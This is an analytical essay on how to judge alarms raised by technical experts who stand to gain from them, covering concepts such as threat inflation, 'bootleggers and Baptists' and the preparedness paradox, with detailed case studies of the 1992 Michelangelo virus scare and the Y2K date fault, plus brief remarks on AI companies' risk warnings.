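# Technical alarms raised by people who stood to gain from them: the historical record and its lessons for AI developers

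## What it means to judge an interested alarm

An interested alarm is a public warning of serious harm, made by a technical expert or body that gains something if people believe it. That gain, or stake, may be sales, grants, authority, rescue or reputation. Anyone who has a stake is an interested party, whether or not it influenced what they said. In early 1992 John McAfee, whose company sold antivirus software, warned that a virus called Michelangelo was about to wipe the disks of a very large number of personal computers. In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists warned that recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms, might create new hazards. They suspended some of their own experiments, which set back their work, at least in the short run. But they had a stake too, since scientists who write their own safety rules may escape stricter ones from a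 legislature.

Outsiders tend to look first at what the person raising an alarm stands to gain, because they can find out who sells the cure for a virus even if they cannot analyse the virus. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), counts interests among the facts about an expert that a novice can more easily learn, and he thinks novices may legitimately use them. If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that one loses credibility. But Goldman applies this only when the novice has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, no evidence of it in the rival, and no other basis for preferring either. Public controversies seldom meet these conditions. Alexander Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when every expert may have an interest, or when nobody knows which of them do, and suggests that this is the usual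 situation. *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for legislators from the Parliament of Australia, lists interests as only one of five things to ask about, along with whether the arguments make sense, how credible the experts are, how many are on each side and what their track records are.

### Four questions

Arguments about interested alarms usually conflate four questions. Was the danger real? Did the evidence available at the time support the claimed size of the danger? Did the person raising the alarm believe it? Did what they stood to gain influence what they said?

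Acid rain was a real danger, but its reach was easy to overstate. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) describes a US federal research programme that reported in 1996 that it had found harm in certain highly sensitive forests, especially high-elevation spruce and fir in the east, and no known harm in most others. A scientist who had warned that acid rain damaged forests was therefore right, but saying that it was damaging most of them was threat inflation, which means stating a danger as larger, likelier or nearer than the evidence supports.

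Someone who has to act on an alarm mainly needs to know whether the danger is real and how large it is. In 1976 US health officials feared a swine flu pandemic and asked President Ford to pay for mass vaccination. His budget office raised three main questions, none of them about motives: how likely the virus was to return, how serious an epidemic would be, and whether scientists fully agreed with the recommendation. Motive is useful as a rough substitute when the direct questions are too hard to answer.

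Judging whether a stake shaped a warning is harder than judging whether the warner lied. A self-serving bias can lead people to sincerely reach the judgement that suits them. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire. Her reputation, and so her future work, depends on giving strong testimony. He also cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. This gap does not prove that anyone lied, or even that money biased the analysis, because the companies may have paid mostly for studies of drugs that already looked good.

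A warning can be right or wrong whether or not the person giving it is sincere. For example, a mechanic who will earn a fee for new brakes may tell a driver that the old ones are about to fail without believing it, and still be right.

| | The brakes were failing (correct) | The brakes were sound (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| **The mechanic believed it (sincere)** | He inspected them and read the wear rightly | He inspected them and misread the wear |
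| **The mechanic did not believe it (insincere)** | He never looked, wanted the sale, and happened to be right | He knew that they were sound and wanted the sale |

The fee is the same in all four cases, so a driver who knows about the fee still does not know which mechanic he has met.

Both of the less obvious cells have plausible examples. The swine flu officials seem to have been sincere but mistaken. A new strain had appeared among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, it resembled the virus of 1918–19, and in their experience no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic. They also relied on shakier ideas about flu returning at fixed intervals, and the epidemic never came. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), by the economist Bruce Yandle, offers a possible example of people who were insincere but correct. In 1998, American corn growers faced a challenge in Congress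 to the subsidy for corn-based ethanol, and they cited global warming as a reason to keep it. If Yandle reads their motives correctly, they cared about the subsidy, but they were right that the planet was warming. Whether ethanol would help was a separate question.

The same confusion turns up in arguments about AI. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) accuses large AI companies of flooding public debate with potential future risks. TheWrap quoted a researcher who had just resigned from the AI developer Anthropic as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone. These claims could both be true, though they sound opposed, because the first is about what the alarm does for the companies and the second is about what people believe. Neither claim establishes whether the danger is real.

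### Four ways an alarm can pay

The most obvious way to profit from an alarm is to sell the remedy. Antivirus companies in 1992 and firms that repaired faulty date handling before the year 2000 sold protection against the problems that people in their trade were warning about, so their sales grew as fear spread.

Research money tends to reward a whole field. Goldman describes how practitioners might habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders, to improve their funding prospects. If they all do this, an outsider cannot detect one member's exaggeration by asking another. Critics have made roughly this charge against biodefence researchers after 2001 and against climate scientists.

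An alarm can also help experts keep control of the rules. If they announce a danger and adopt their own restrictions, they may prevent outsiders from imposing stricter ones, which is known as preemption. The benefit doesn't appear in anyone's financial accounts, because it consists of avoiding a law. An industry may go further and welcome public rules that it can shape to serve itself, which is known as regulatory capture.

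The last way to gain from an alarm is to be rescued because of it. A bank that warns of general collapse unless the government steps in, as banks and officials did in 2008, may be among the first to fail if no help comes. What it stands to lose is almost the same as the danger it warns about. A firm close to ruin may understand the trouble best and also have the strongest reason to describe it as a threat to everyone.

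### Bootleggers and Baptists

An alarm usually has several groups behind it, and their reasons may have little in common. Bruce Yandle named this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), written while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Baptists lobbied for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they objected to drink. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported the same laws because the closures removed their legal competitors for a day. In his 1999 restatement, Yandle argued that lasting social regulation arises when both kinds of group demand it. The Baptists supply a moral case that politicians can repeat in public, and the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. He added that bootleggers care about the details of a law, since they want a ban on Sunday sales but would never support a ban on Sunday drinking.

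The two groups need not conspire or even speak to each other. When courts and regulators closed federal forests in the Pacific Northwest to protect the northern spotted owl, loggers lost access to more than five million acres of timberland and lumber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had its own land, earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, up 81% from a year earlier. Environmentalists would have wanted to save the owl whatever happened to Weyerhaeuser's profits. Yandle and his grandson Adam Smith, both economists, later sorted such alliances into four kinds, according to a review in Carolina Journal. In the covert kind, commercial interests borrow moral language. In the noncooperative kind, both sides pursue similar ends without working together. In the cooperative kind, the bootleggers directly support Baptist groups. In the coordinated kind, politicians assemble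 the coalition themselves.

Applied to alarms, the theory helps explain why a profitable warning may also have honest supporters, and why finding a profiteer among them does not discredit the rest. It does not help decide whether drink does harm. It is also a weak test for suspicious alarms, since Yandle himself says bootleggers and Baptists turn up everywhere once one knows to look. One person can even be both. The Cato Institute, which published his book with Smith, quotes its conclusion that everyone is at least "a little bit Bootlegger, a little bit Baptist".

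### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is that a successful response to an alarm prevents the harm that would have shown the alarm to be right. An engineer reports a cracked bridge, the city repairs it, the bridge stands, and drivers conclude that the crack was trivial. But the bridge would also have stood if the crack really had been trivial, so its survival does not show whether the engineer or the drivers were right. Settling that requires knowing what would have happened if nobody had acted. A partial response sometimes provides evidence of this, though few cases are as clear as the swine flu programme of 1976. It reached only about 40 million of some 200 million Americans, by Hansen and Tickner's account. The feared epidemic did not break out among the 160 million who went unvaccinated, and vaccination can hardly explain that.

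### Five kinds of evidence on motive

Nobody can observe sincerity directly, so later judges have inferred it from statements made before the stake existed, private records, losses the warner bore, the views of people with no stake or an opposite one, and the warner's conduct after the outcome was known.

If someone gave the same warning before there was money in it, the money did not cause their opinion. Often the belief comes first and leads to the stake, as when a programmer worries about viruses and then founds a company to stop them. But an early statement rules out the stake's influence only on the claims made in that statement. If the programmer spoke of thousands of infected machines before founding the company and of millions afterwards, the stake may still explain the larger number.

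Private records can expose a gap between what people said in public and what they thought. Kayser-Bril recounts a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where cigarette executives decided to respond to the scientific findings on smoking by asking for more evidence. Knowing about that meeting changes how a public call for more research reads. The case involves an interested reassurance rather than an alarm, but private records can help judge alarms in the same way. When private and public statements match, they are evidence that the speaker was sincere, though not that the belief was accurate. Records can also be incomplete. According to the minutes of the federal vaccine committee that met in March 1976, its members never really discussed holding swine flu vaccine in a stockpile until the threat became clearer. Yet Hansen and Tickner cite experts who say that the head of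 the Center for Disease Control discussed the option with a few members during a break.

Sacrifices are persuasive because people seldom give something up to support a claim they think is false. The biologists' suspension of their experiments therefore counts in their favour. But a sacrifice has to be weighed against what people gain from it. Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with the owl rules, but its profits suggest that this was not a sacrifice overall. A short pause in research might likewise be a small sacrifice if it helps avoid a permanent law. People have also made real sacrifices for beliefs that turned out to be wrong.

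If people with nothing to gain reach the same view, the stake is no longer needed to explain it. How much their agreement adds depends on how independent they are, and Goldman makes this exact. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H and expert Y concurs. Y's agreement adds evidence for H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

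If an official would repeat a vendor's estimate 80% of the time whether the alarm was correct or not, the official's agreement adds no evidence. A hundred officials and reporters who repeat one vendor's estimate therefore count as one source. Agreement does add evidence if the official ran a separate experiment, or looked for flaws in the vendor's reasoning and could have found them. Even then, it is mainly evidence about whether the alarm was correct, since the vendor may have reached a sound figure for bad reasons.

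People who stand to lose from an alarm are strong witnesses when they concede the danger, but if they deny it, they are just another interested party. Hansen and Tickner, drawing partly on leaked documents, report that some regulated companies recruited reputable scientists to call on if a product came under suspicion.

People probably overinterpret a warner's conduct after the outcome more than any other evidence of sincerity. A warner who admits a mistake behaves as a sincere person would. In 2004, ten of the researchers who wrote a 1998 paper suggesting a link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism withdrew that interpretation of their findings; large studies had by then found no association. But a withdrawal can also protect a reputation, and sincere people also cling to failed forecasts. Changes of position on policy are no easier to interpret. The AI Now Institute contrasts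 the 2023 testimony of Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, that regulation was "essential" with his lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. That contrast is as consistent with a change of mind as with insincerity from the start.

### The six cases

The cases that follow are the Michelangelo virus of 1992, the Y2K date fault, biodefence after 2001, climate science, the recombinant DNA pause of 1974–75 and the 2008 bailout. Together they cover all four ways an alarm can benefit the people who raise it. In each case, people with technical knowledge warned of serious harm and visibly stood to gain, and others have since argued over their motives.

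They are also famous, and famous cases are not a random sample, because people remember alarms that failed spectacularly or moved a great deal of money and forget those that engineers dealt with quietly. Even an alarm's reputation for having been false is unreliable. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases met this standard: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of American corn. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

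That result can't be read as a failure rate for alarms in general, because the 88 were a collection of accusations, a small number of works supplied most of them, and the test excluded scares on which no government acted, such as the one over the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine. But it is a reason to distrust the popular verdict on any single case. When the European Environment Agency looked for false alarms to include in an earlier volume, it found none strong enough, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Y2K was among the possibilities for future study. Six well-known cases can show that a given combination of motive and outcome occurs, but not how often.

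## The Michelangelo virus of 1992

Michelangelo was a boot-sector virus, meaning it sat in the small part of a disk that a computer reads first when it starts. Graham Cluley's *Memories of the Michelangelo virus* (2012) describes how a PC usually caught it. Someone left an infected floppy disk in the drive overnight, and in the morning the PC tried to start from the floppy instead of its hard disk. The attempt failed with an error message, but by then the virus had copied itself to the hard disk. From there it copied itself to every floppy the owner used, unless the floppy was write-protected. It did nothing worse until 6 March. If the owner started the machine on that date, in any year, the virus overwrote parts of the hard disk with random data and made everything on it inaccessible.

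Roger Riordan, an Australian antivirus expert who examined the virus in February 1991, named it Michelangelo because a friend born on 6 March mentioned that he shared the artist's birthday. The virus had no other connection with the artist.

Nobody knew how many machines carried the virus. Few PCs were on a network, and an infected one behaved normally on every day but the trigger date, so most owners had no reason to look. Antivirus companies heard from the customers who called them and had to guess about everyone else. Surveys were little better, as two IBM researchers, Kephart and White, explained in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, which they presented at a New York conference a week after the trigger date. Some surveys asked people to remember infections from up to two years earlier. One by the market research firm Dataquest didn't make clear whether it was asking about outbreaks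 or infected machines. The New York Times misreported its results, saying that 63% of 600,000 PC users had experienced a virus, when Dataquest had measured the share of organisations that had met at least one. Kephart and White estimated that such reports made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was.

### Where the five million came from

Within two weeks of the trigger date, Rob Rosenberger (1992) compiled a day-by-day timeline of the news coverage in *Michelangelo fiasco*. John McAfee is fairly cautious in its first entries. On 29 January the news agency UPI reported his view that Michelangelo was the third most commonly reported virus. It made up 14% of infection reports, apparently about 6,000 in the previous year. McAfee noted that each report came from a site, which might have one infected machine or a hundred. Taken literally, that means between 6,000 and 600,000 infected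 machines at the sites that had reported. On 11 February Reuters put the worldwide total at five million and named McAfee as the source, but nothing in the timeline accounts for the higher figure.

Reporters soon stopped attributing the estimate of five million computers to McAfee. On 21 February a product manager at Central Point Software, one of McAfee's competitors, also told the Associated Press (AP) that as many as five million computers might suffer. She was probably repeating McAfee's figure, as Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us* (2012) suggests, though it looked like a second opinion. By 2 March the AP was writing that the virus lay dormant in "an estimated 5 million" PCs, and television newsreaders repeated the sentence. On the trigger date, *Michelangelo virus may hit systems today*, in the Southeast Missourian, a local paper, gave the same estimate without naming a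 source.

McAfee had meanwhile changed his figure. On 2 March he told the "Today" show that "there are over a million systems infected now". That was a fifth of the figure then circulating, but he presented it as a fact, not an estimate.

Aryeh Goretsky, who worked closely with McAfee from 1989 to 1995, later said that the press had distorted a more careful answer. According to Goretsky, whom David Harley quotes in Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee & Michelangelo*, a reporter asked how many computers had the virus. McAfee replied that he didn't know, that it could be 5,000 or five million, and that there were no data to settle it. Reporters kept the upper figure, first as "as many as five million" and then as "five million". Goretsky is sympathetic to McAfee and wrote this some eighteen years later. He also told an interviewer, in WeLiveSecurity's *Aryeh's mousing memoirs* (2010), that a lot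 of material from the company's early years was never saved or was lost.

McAfee gave a different explanation. He told George Smith, who wrote *The Little Virus That Didn't*, a post-mortem for the American Journalism Review, that the projection came from a study that had found the virus on 15% of computers at 600 sites. If he had such a study, he did have data, contrary to Goretsky's recollection. Smith also quotes him as having told reporters "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick". Smith puts the number of computers in the United States at more than 35 million, and 15% of that is a little over five million, so this may be how McAfee arrived at the top of his range. The estimate is sound only if the 600 sites were typical. Smith does not report how McAfee chose them, and they would not have been typical if they had called an antivirus company for help.

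Klaus Brunnstein, a virus expert at Hamburg University, gave the largest estimate, though he had no product to sell. On 3 March he told Reuters that the virus had infected 15% of PCs in Germany, and he put the American share at 25%, or about 15 million machines by Rosenberger's estimate. His university gave away its detection program, and 28 mailbags of requests arrived after he announced it on German television. He may have enjoyed the attention, but a sales motive can't explain his figures, and guesswork could have greatly inflated them without one.

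### Why people believed it

Several manufacturers had shipped the virus to their own customers. Leading Edge sold up to 500 infected computers in December 1991, and Da Vinci Systems sent out about 900 infected disks in January. On 2 March Intel, which made antivirus software itself, stopped shipping a network printing program after finding Michelangelo in 839 packages. These cases proved that the virus was real and that careful buyers could get it from reputable firms. McAfee later said this was the important part of the story. But the cases add up to fewer than 2,300 computers, disks and packages, so anyone who estimated millions of infections had to assume that a great many more had gone unnoticed.

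Some reporters questioned the warnings early. On 17 February, eighteen days before the trigger date, John Burgess of the Washington Post wrote that it was unclear whether large numbers of machines were infected and that past virus scares had often been overblown. He also asked about motives. Martin Tibor, a data recovery consultant, had phoned newsrooms to publicise the virus and gained one client from the calls. He conceded that he had partly hoped to attract business, but said his main aim was to warn people.

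### Who gained

Sellers of antivirus software did far better than Tibor. Joshua Quittner reported in *Software Hard Sell* (New York Newsday, 1992) that antivirus sales at the discount retailer Egghead rose 3,000%. An executive at Norton, the Symantec brand, said its antivirus sales had increased fivefold. Egghead offered a special "Michelangelo Edition" of Norton's program for $4.99. Symantec also gave away a tool that removed only Michelangelo, and claimed that more than 250,000 people obtained it. Free tools helped the public but also advertised the full product, and Quittner describes them as increasing its sales. CompuServe, an online service that charged by the hour, earned more than $100,000 from people looking for advice and downloading antivirus programs.

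McAfee's company could profit from the scare more easily than most because it distributed its software electronically and didn't have to wait for boxed copies. But McAfee maintained that the scare had hurt him in the short term. His software was shareware, which people could copy freely and pay for later, and his staff spent their time answering calls from people who hadn't paid.

The company history *Network Associates, Inc* puts McAfee Associates' 1991 revenue at $6.9 million, an average of $1.7 million a quarter. In a press release, McAfee Associates (1993) gave its revenue for the first half of 1993 and the increase over a year earlier, which imply revenue of about $6.3 million in the first half of 1992. The same calculation gives about $2.9 million for the quarter of the scare and $3.4 million for the next. These rough figures make a serious loss unlikely, but they aren't clear proof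 of a windfall, since sales had already more than quadrupled between 1990 and 1991.

The larger gain came from selling shares. Quittner reported in April 1992 that venture capitalists had recently put $10 million into the company and, according to McAfee, were waiting to sell stock to the public. The company went public on 6 October 1992, seven months after the trigger date, and raised $42 million. Cluley thinks the publicity helped. But the company already led the market, and 62% of antivirus users had bought licences from it by November 1991, so it might well have gone public without Michelangelo.

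### What happened on 6 March

The virus destroyed data on a few thousand machines at most. That was the worldwide total of affected computers that AP and USA Today found when they tried to trace the damage, and it wrongly included 2,400 at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The institute had 400 computers infected with viruses of any kind, few of them with Michelangelo. AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs. Boston University reported three cases among 2,000.

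Estimates of the worldwide total are little more reliable than the forecasts were. Alan Solomon, who ran the British antivirus company where Cluley worked, estimated between 5,000 and 10,000, and Harley does not know how he reached that figure. McAfee arrived at 10,000 by counting the victims who called him and guessing that they were 5% of the total, which implies about 500 calls. Cluley recalls a few dozen reports at Solomon's company and doubts some of them, because anyone whose computer failed that day was likely to blame the virus.

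IBM had better evidence because its researchers no longer relied on people's memories. They followed a fixed population of several hundred thousand PCs, mostly American, in organisations where staff used antivirus software and reported every virus to a central office. They counted each arrival of a virus from outside as one incident, however many machines it infected, and recorded the date, the place, the virus and the number of machines. Since viruses rarely spread far inside these organisations, the rate of incidents reflected how common viruses were elsewhere. If the organisations' defences stayed the same, twice as many infections in the world should produce about twice as many incidents.

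In the last quarter of 1991, viruses of all kinds from outside infected about 0.1% of the PCs in the sample. The rate in the third quarter was 0.90 incidents per 1,000 PCs. Kephart and White got 0.82 for the third quarter when they converted Dataquest's survey answers into the same unit, though they warned that the agreement might be a coincidence. Their later paper, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), again found that a surprisingly small fraction of machines in well-protected businesses became infected, and that viruses spread more slowly than exponentially.

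These rates can't be turned directly into a world total, because the sample was better defended than most homes and universities. But they make millions of Michelangelo infections very hard to believe. Even if the world had 100 million PCs, five million infections would have meant one PC in twenty. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports that IBM estimated at the time that Michelangelo would destroy data on about as many machines on 6 March as ordinary hardware failures would.

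### Did the publicity prevent the damage?

Many of those who had spread the alarm said it had worked. McAfee attributed the low damage partly to the precautions people took, and John Schneidawind of USA Today thought that "everyone's PC would have crashed" without the coverage. California's computer information manager said much the same. This argument, known as the preparedness paradox, should be tested because people did take precautions on a large scale, and in some places they queued round the block for antivirus software.

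If five million machines had the virus and 10,000 lost data, then 499 out of every 500 infected machines lost no data. For publicity to explain this, their owners must have removed the virus or left the machines off that day. A bug that prevented the virus from triggering on many older PCs would account for some of them, but it is hard to believe that warnings reached the owners of nearly all the rest.

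The rush to check also gave a rough measure of how common viruses were. In the two weeks before 6 March, reports of viruses in IBM's sample rose to unprecedented levels, as people found infections that had sat unnoticed for days or weeks. They found the Stoned virus, which did little more than display a message, about three times as often as Michelangelo. If the same ratio held worldwide, five million cases of Michelangelo would have meant about fifteen million of Stoned. Even then, the numbers were small. The scale on White and colleagues' chart of this period runs only to 0.4 incidents per 1,000 PCs in two weeks.

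The publicity did some good. White and colleagues think their organisations would probably have caught the same infections within weeks anyway, but for a disk carrying Michelangelo, a few weeks later would have been too late. There were also fewer incidents over the next few months, partly because people had removed viruses that might otherwise have stayed hidden for a long time. The vendors' reply could therefore explain why 10,000 machines lost data and not, say, 30,000, but it can't explain why the number was so far below five million.

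### How others judged McAfee, and what he believed

Much of the criticism came from people in the same business. Charles Rutstein of the National Computer Security Association, a for-profit group, said he had told reporters early on to expect no more than 10,000 infections, and called five million "just ridiculous". Peter Tippett, chairman of the antivirus company Certus, told the AP that a user was more likely to spill coffee on the keyboard than to get the virus. Tippett was not habitually sceptical; he had predicted that viruses in general would multiply exponentially until they reached about a fifth of all computers. IBM, another doubter, also produced antivirus software. These critics all stood to sell more if the public panicked, which makes their doubts more persuasive, although a vendor might also enjoy embarrassing the market leader.

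Other critics objected to McAfee's methods. Ken Wasch, head of the Software Publishers Association, granted that McAfee knew about viruses but said his tactics were "designed to sell *his* software". Wasch also dismissed the Computer Virus Industry Association, which McAfee had founded and chaired, as nothing more than McAfee himself. Reporters had often identified McAfee as the association's chairman. He denied that it was a front but agreed that it depended on his company for much of its data.

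The press turned on McAfee as soon as the day passed quietly. On 6 March the AP's Bart Ziegler wrote that reports had often failed to mention who stood to benefit from the projections. An AP editor, Rick Gladstone, admitted to Smith that quoting the figure of five million had been a "big oversight". The damage extended to McAfee's competitors. By December 1993, according to an article reprinted in Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), people saw the industry's predictions as "self-serving at best". In a kinder message to one of McAfee's employees, Rutstein said the hype would be justified if it had saved one critical machine at, say, a hospital.

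McAfee probably believed that the virus was dangerous and fairly common. He had ranked it third before the story took off, and manufacturers were shipping it. Whether he believed that more than a million systems were infected is much more doubtful. If Goretsky is right, McAfee knew he had no data and so had no grounds for giving television viewers that figure. If he instead relied on the study of 600 sites, he may have been sincere, but he was generalizing to the whole world from a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

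His later conduct is inconclusive. He resigned from the National Computer Security Association on 9 March and three days later missed a New York conference where he was due to speak, apparently the one at which Kephart and White presented their figures. Either embarrassment or a quarrel with his critics would explain both. In April he warned Quittner about "the next major nightmare", a tool for disguising viruses, and insisted that exaggeration did not benefit him in any way. That is hard to believe, because his investors were waiting to sell shares.

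His failure to correct the five million figure in February matters more. Reuters attributed it to him on the 11th, and Rosenberger's timeline records no public correction from him over the next three weeks, although reporters were calling him constantly. By his own account, he had given them a range whose top was a hundred times its bottom, so he could have told any of them that the lower figure was just as possible.

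## Y2K: the fault, the warnings and the market for repairs

The Michelangelo scare lasted a few weeks, but Y2K, short for "year 2000", occupied companies and governments for about five years and cost the United States alone roughly $100 billion. Many computers stored only the last two digits of a year, and programmers warned that these machines would misread dates once 2000 began. Hardly anyone denied that the fault existed, but people disagreed about how many machines had it, how much harm it could do, and how far the sellers of repairs had influenced the answers.

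### How the fault worked

Suppose that a bank's program finds the age of an account by subtracting the year in which the customer opened it from the current year, and that she opened hers in 1985. In 1999 the program calculates 99 − 85 = 14, which is correct. In 2000 it calculates

00 − 85 = −85.

In 2000, a program that stores years as two digits subtracts 85 from 00 to find the age of an account opened in 1985, and gets −85 instead of 15. The program might stop, or it might use −85 to calculate interest and pass the result to other programs. Comparisons also go wrong, because 00 is smaller than 99. A payment made in 2000 appears older than one made in 1999, and a credit card that expires in 2000 appears to have expired already.

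Similar errors could happen long before 2000. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes how Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old American, was invited in 1992 to join a class of four-year-olds. She was born in 1888, so calculating her age from two-digit years gave 92 − 88 = 4.

Two-digit years once made sense because they saved space. Businesses kept records on punched cards with only eighty columns, and according to The New York Review of Books, computer memory cost about a million times as much in 1960 as in 1999. Programmers also assumed someone would replace their programs long before the century ended.

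Programmers could repair a program in two main ways. They could expand every year to four digits, which also meant changing the stored data and every other program that exchanged data with the repaired one. Or they could keep two digits and add a rule, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. This method, called windowing, was cheaper but would fail again once dates passed the end of the range. With either method, finding the dates was a large part of the work. A bank might run more than 50,000 programs, and many companies no longer had the latest source code for the ones they depended on.

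### Calendars and counters

The most frightening predictions were about embedded chips, the small processors that control lifts, factory machinery, hospital equipment and power stations. Unlike a wrong bill, which a bank could correct, a failed power grid would stop everything that depended on it.

Only chips that tracked the calendar date could fail. Most chips in cars and aircraft counted hours or days of use, which was enough to signal that a service was due. Video recorders and coffee makers didn't track the real date either. Payroll, insurance, airline booking and card payment systems did use calendar dates, as did some security doors and industrial controllers. The New York Review of Books put the number of chips worldwide at about 50 billion and reported that most estimates put the share of devices with a risky calendar function at 1 to 2%. Nobody could be sure which devices those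 were without testing them.

Test results for embedded systems varied widely. Action 2000, the British government's awareness campaign, reported that about 5% failed, including between 50% and 80% of the more sophisticated ones. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 of them (10%) used dates, of which about three (4%) had a problem. Part of the gap may come from differences in what testers counted as a failure, since a device that merely printed the wrong year was faulty but harmless.

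The economist John Quiggin thought that dangerous failures were unlikely in principle. He points out in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that a device that needed the right date to work would already have failed whenever someone changed its battery and reset its clock. This is a good argument about devices designed by competent engineers, but not all devices were designed that well. A different date fault caused damage at the end of 1996, when a controller at an aluminium plant mishandled the last day of a leap year, shut the plant down and damaged equipment.

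### Who warned, and when

The first warnings came from programmers, long before anyone could make money from them. *Distributing Liability* (Mulvin, 2020) traces the earliest to Bob Bemer, who wrote in a computer company's journal in 1971 that shortened years called for "extreme caution". In 1979 he wrote that programs might fail in 2000. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer operator, noticed the problem in 1978 and told his boss. He recalled to Columbia Engineering that his boss replied that somebody would fix it in the next 22 years.

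One early warning hurt the person who gave it. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) describes working at a British bank in 1986, when it was installing new accounting software. His boss, the computer security manager, pointed out that the software used two-digit years and would start to fail in 1999. The bank's leaders told the manager that the board had approved the plan and that they would tolerate no opposition. The manager resigned a few months later, and the bank eventually spent a fortune on the repair he had predicted.

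De Jager brought the problem to a wider audience in 1993 with an article in the trade magazine Computerworld, which ran it as "Doomsday 2000". Y2K then became his full-time job, which gave him a stake in it, but his message stayed fairly modest. He said he never fixed a line of code himself and only wanted people to test their systems, and in 1999 he told reporters that it would be safe to fly on New Year's Eve.

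In May 1995 a survey of 535 British organisations found that 70% of computing managers were fully aware of the Y2K problem, but only 15% of senior managers were. The next year the government, an employers' federation and the trade association for software and computing services sponsored Taskforce 2000 to publicise the problem. Some of the association's members could expect to do the repairs. By 1997 most audit firms had written to their clients about Y2K. President Clinton created a council on it in February 1998, and the G8 leaders discussed it that May.

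The programmers had warned that particular programs would fail, but people now warned about whole economies. Route Fifty's *2000 could cause recession, experts say* (1998) reported that Edward Yardeni, chief economist of the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, told a conference that year that it was "time to prepare for trouble". He put the chance of a severe worldwide recession at 70%, later 60%. Edward Yourdon, a well-known author of programming textbooks, wrote a book with his daughter whose scenarios ranged from a few days' trouble to a ten-year depression. He was probably sincere, since he moved from New York to New Mexico to avoid the chaos he expected in cities.

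These warnings were not all independent. When Anderson briefed colleagues at Cambridge University in 1998, he relied on Yardeni for the risk to the stock market and on Thomas for the risk to air travel. Thomas was then running the Y2K consulting business of the accountancy firm Deloitte. Anderson was not selling repairs, but his agreement on those points added little evidence.

### How analysts priced the repairs

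The best-known forecast of repair costs came from the Gartner Group, a market analysis firm, which put them at $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996) explains the upper figure. Gartner assumed that owners would check and rewrite every line of code in use. It multiplied 575 billion lines by $1.10 a line, which comes to a little over $600 billion.

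Charles Billingsley, an analyst at Input, a rival firm, objected that about 80% of date routines played no part in calculations, so owners could leave those alone. That would reduce the bill to $120 billion. Bruce Hall of Gartner answered that owners would still have to pay to find out which routines mattered. He added that one client had searched about 55 million lines of code and found roughly a million date routines, of which 75% might need repair. Hall was right about the cost of checking, but a single client is weak evidence for a worldwide rate.

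Input's own forecast was $56 billion. It estimated that the thousand largest corporations would spend $28 billion and assumed that this was half the total. That method was hardly more rigorous, but two firms in the same trade, with much the same reasons to want attention, had produced forecasts that differed by a factor of ten. The bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter put the worldwide cost at about a seventh of Gartner's figure, and a New York Times reporter noted that hardly anyone paid attention. As with Michelangelo, the press chose which forecasts to repeat and the largest number spread most widely, which could have happened even if every forecaster had been honest.

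Some thought Gartner's figure was too low. In *Numbers Add Up to a Bigger Year 2000 Disaster*, Strassmann (1997) estimated the cost at $294 billion for the United States alone. He counted function points, a measure of what a program does, instead of lines of code, because the same task takes far more lines in some programming languages than in others. He also included costs that others had left out, such as correcting databases. But $100 billion of his total was for lawsuits, not repairs, and he took much of his data from Capers Jones, who ran a software consultancy.

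By November 1999, a study for the US Commerce Department, *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), had estimated that American businesses and agencies would spend about $100 billion, roughly half of what Strassmann had expected before counting lawsuits. Programming had become far cheaper than forecasters assumed. According to Thomas, repairs cost $1 to $2 a line in 1996 and people expected them to cost more than $4 by 1998, but automated tools cut the price to a few cents.

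Worldwide totals are much less certain. De Jager estimates $300 billion to $400 billion, and Thomas estimates $300 billion to $500 billion but admits that the evidence is poor. These figures fall within Gartner's range but do little to confirm it, because nobody measured the total and much of the money bought new systems that companies would have needed eventually.

### Who stood to gain and who stood to lose

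Consultants earned fees on a scale few had seen before. Deloitte hired an aircraft hangar and filled local hotels with its staff to handle the work for General Motors in Europe. Ambasna-Jones's *Did software wolves cry BUG in Y2K?* quotes Steve Ingram, a Deloitte director, as saying that firms could charge a premium for both software and services "as long as you hit the date". Programmers who knew the old business language COBOL came out of retirement for high salaries.

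Manufacturers and software companies gained when customers replaced a system instead of repairing it. Consultants often recommended replacement because it was more profitable. Oracle and SAP, which sold large packages for running a company's accounts and stock, reported record results, though Y2K was not the only reason to buy their products. Thomas makes the more damaging charge that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to upgrade. He profited from Y2K and still defends the repair effort, which makes him a credible witness on this point.

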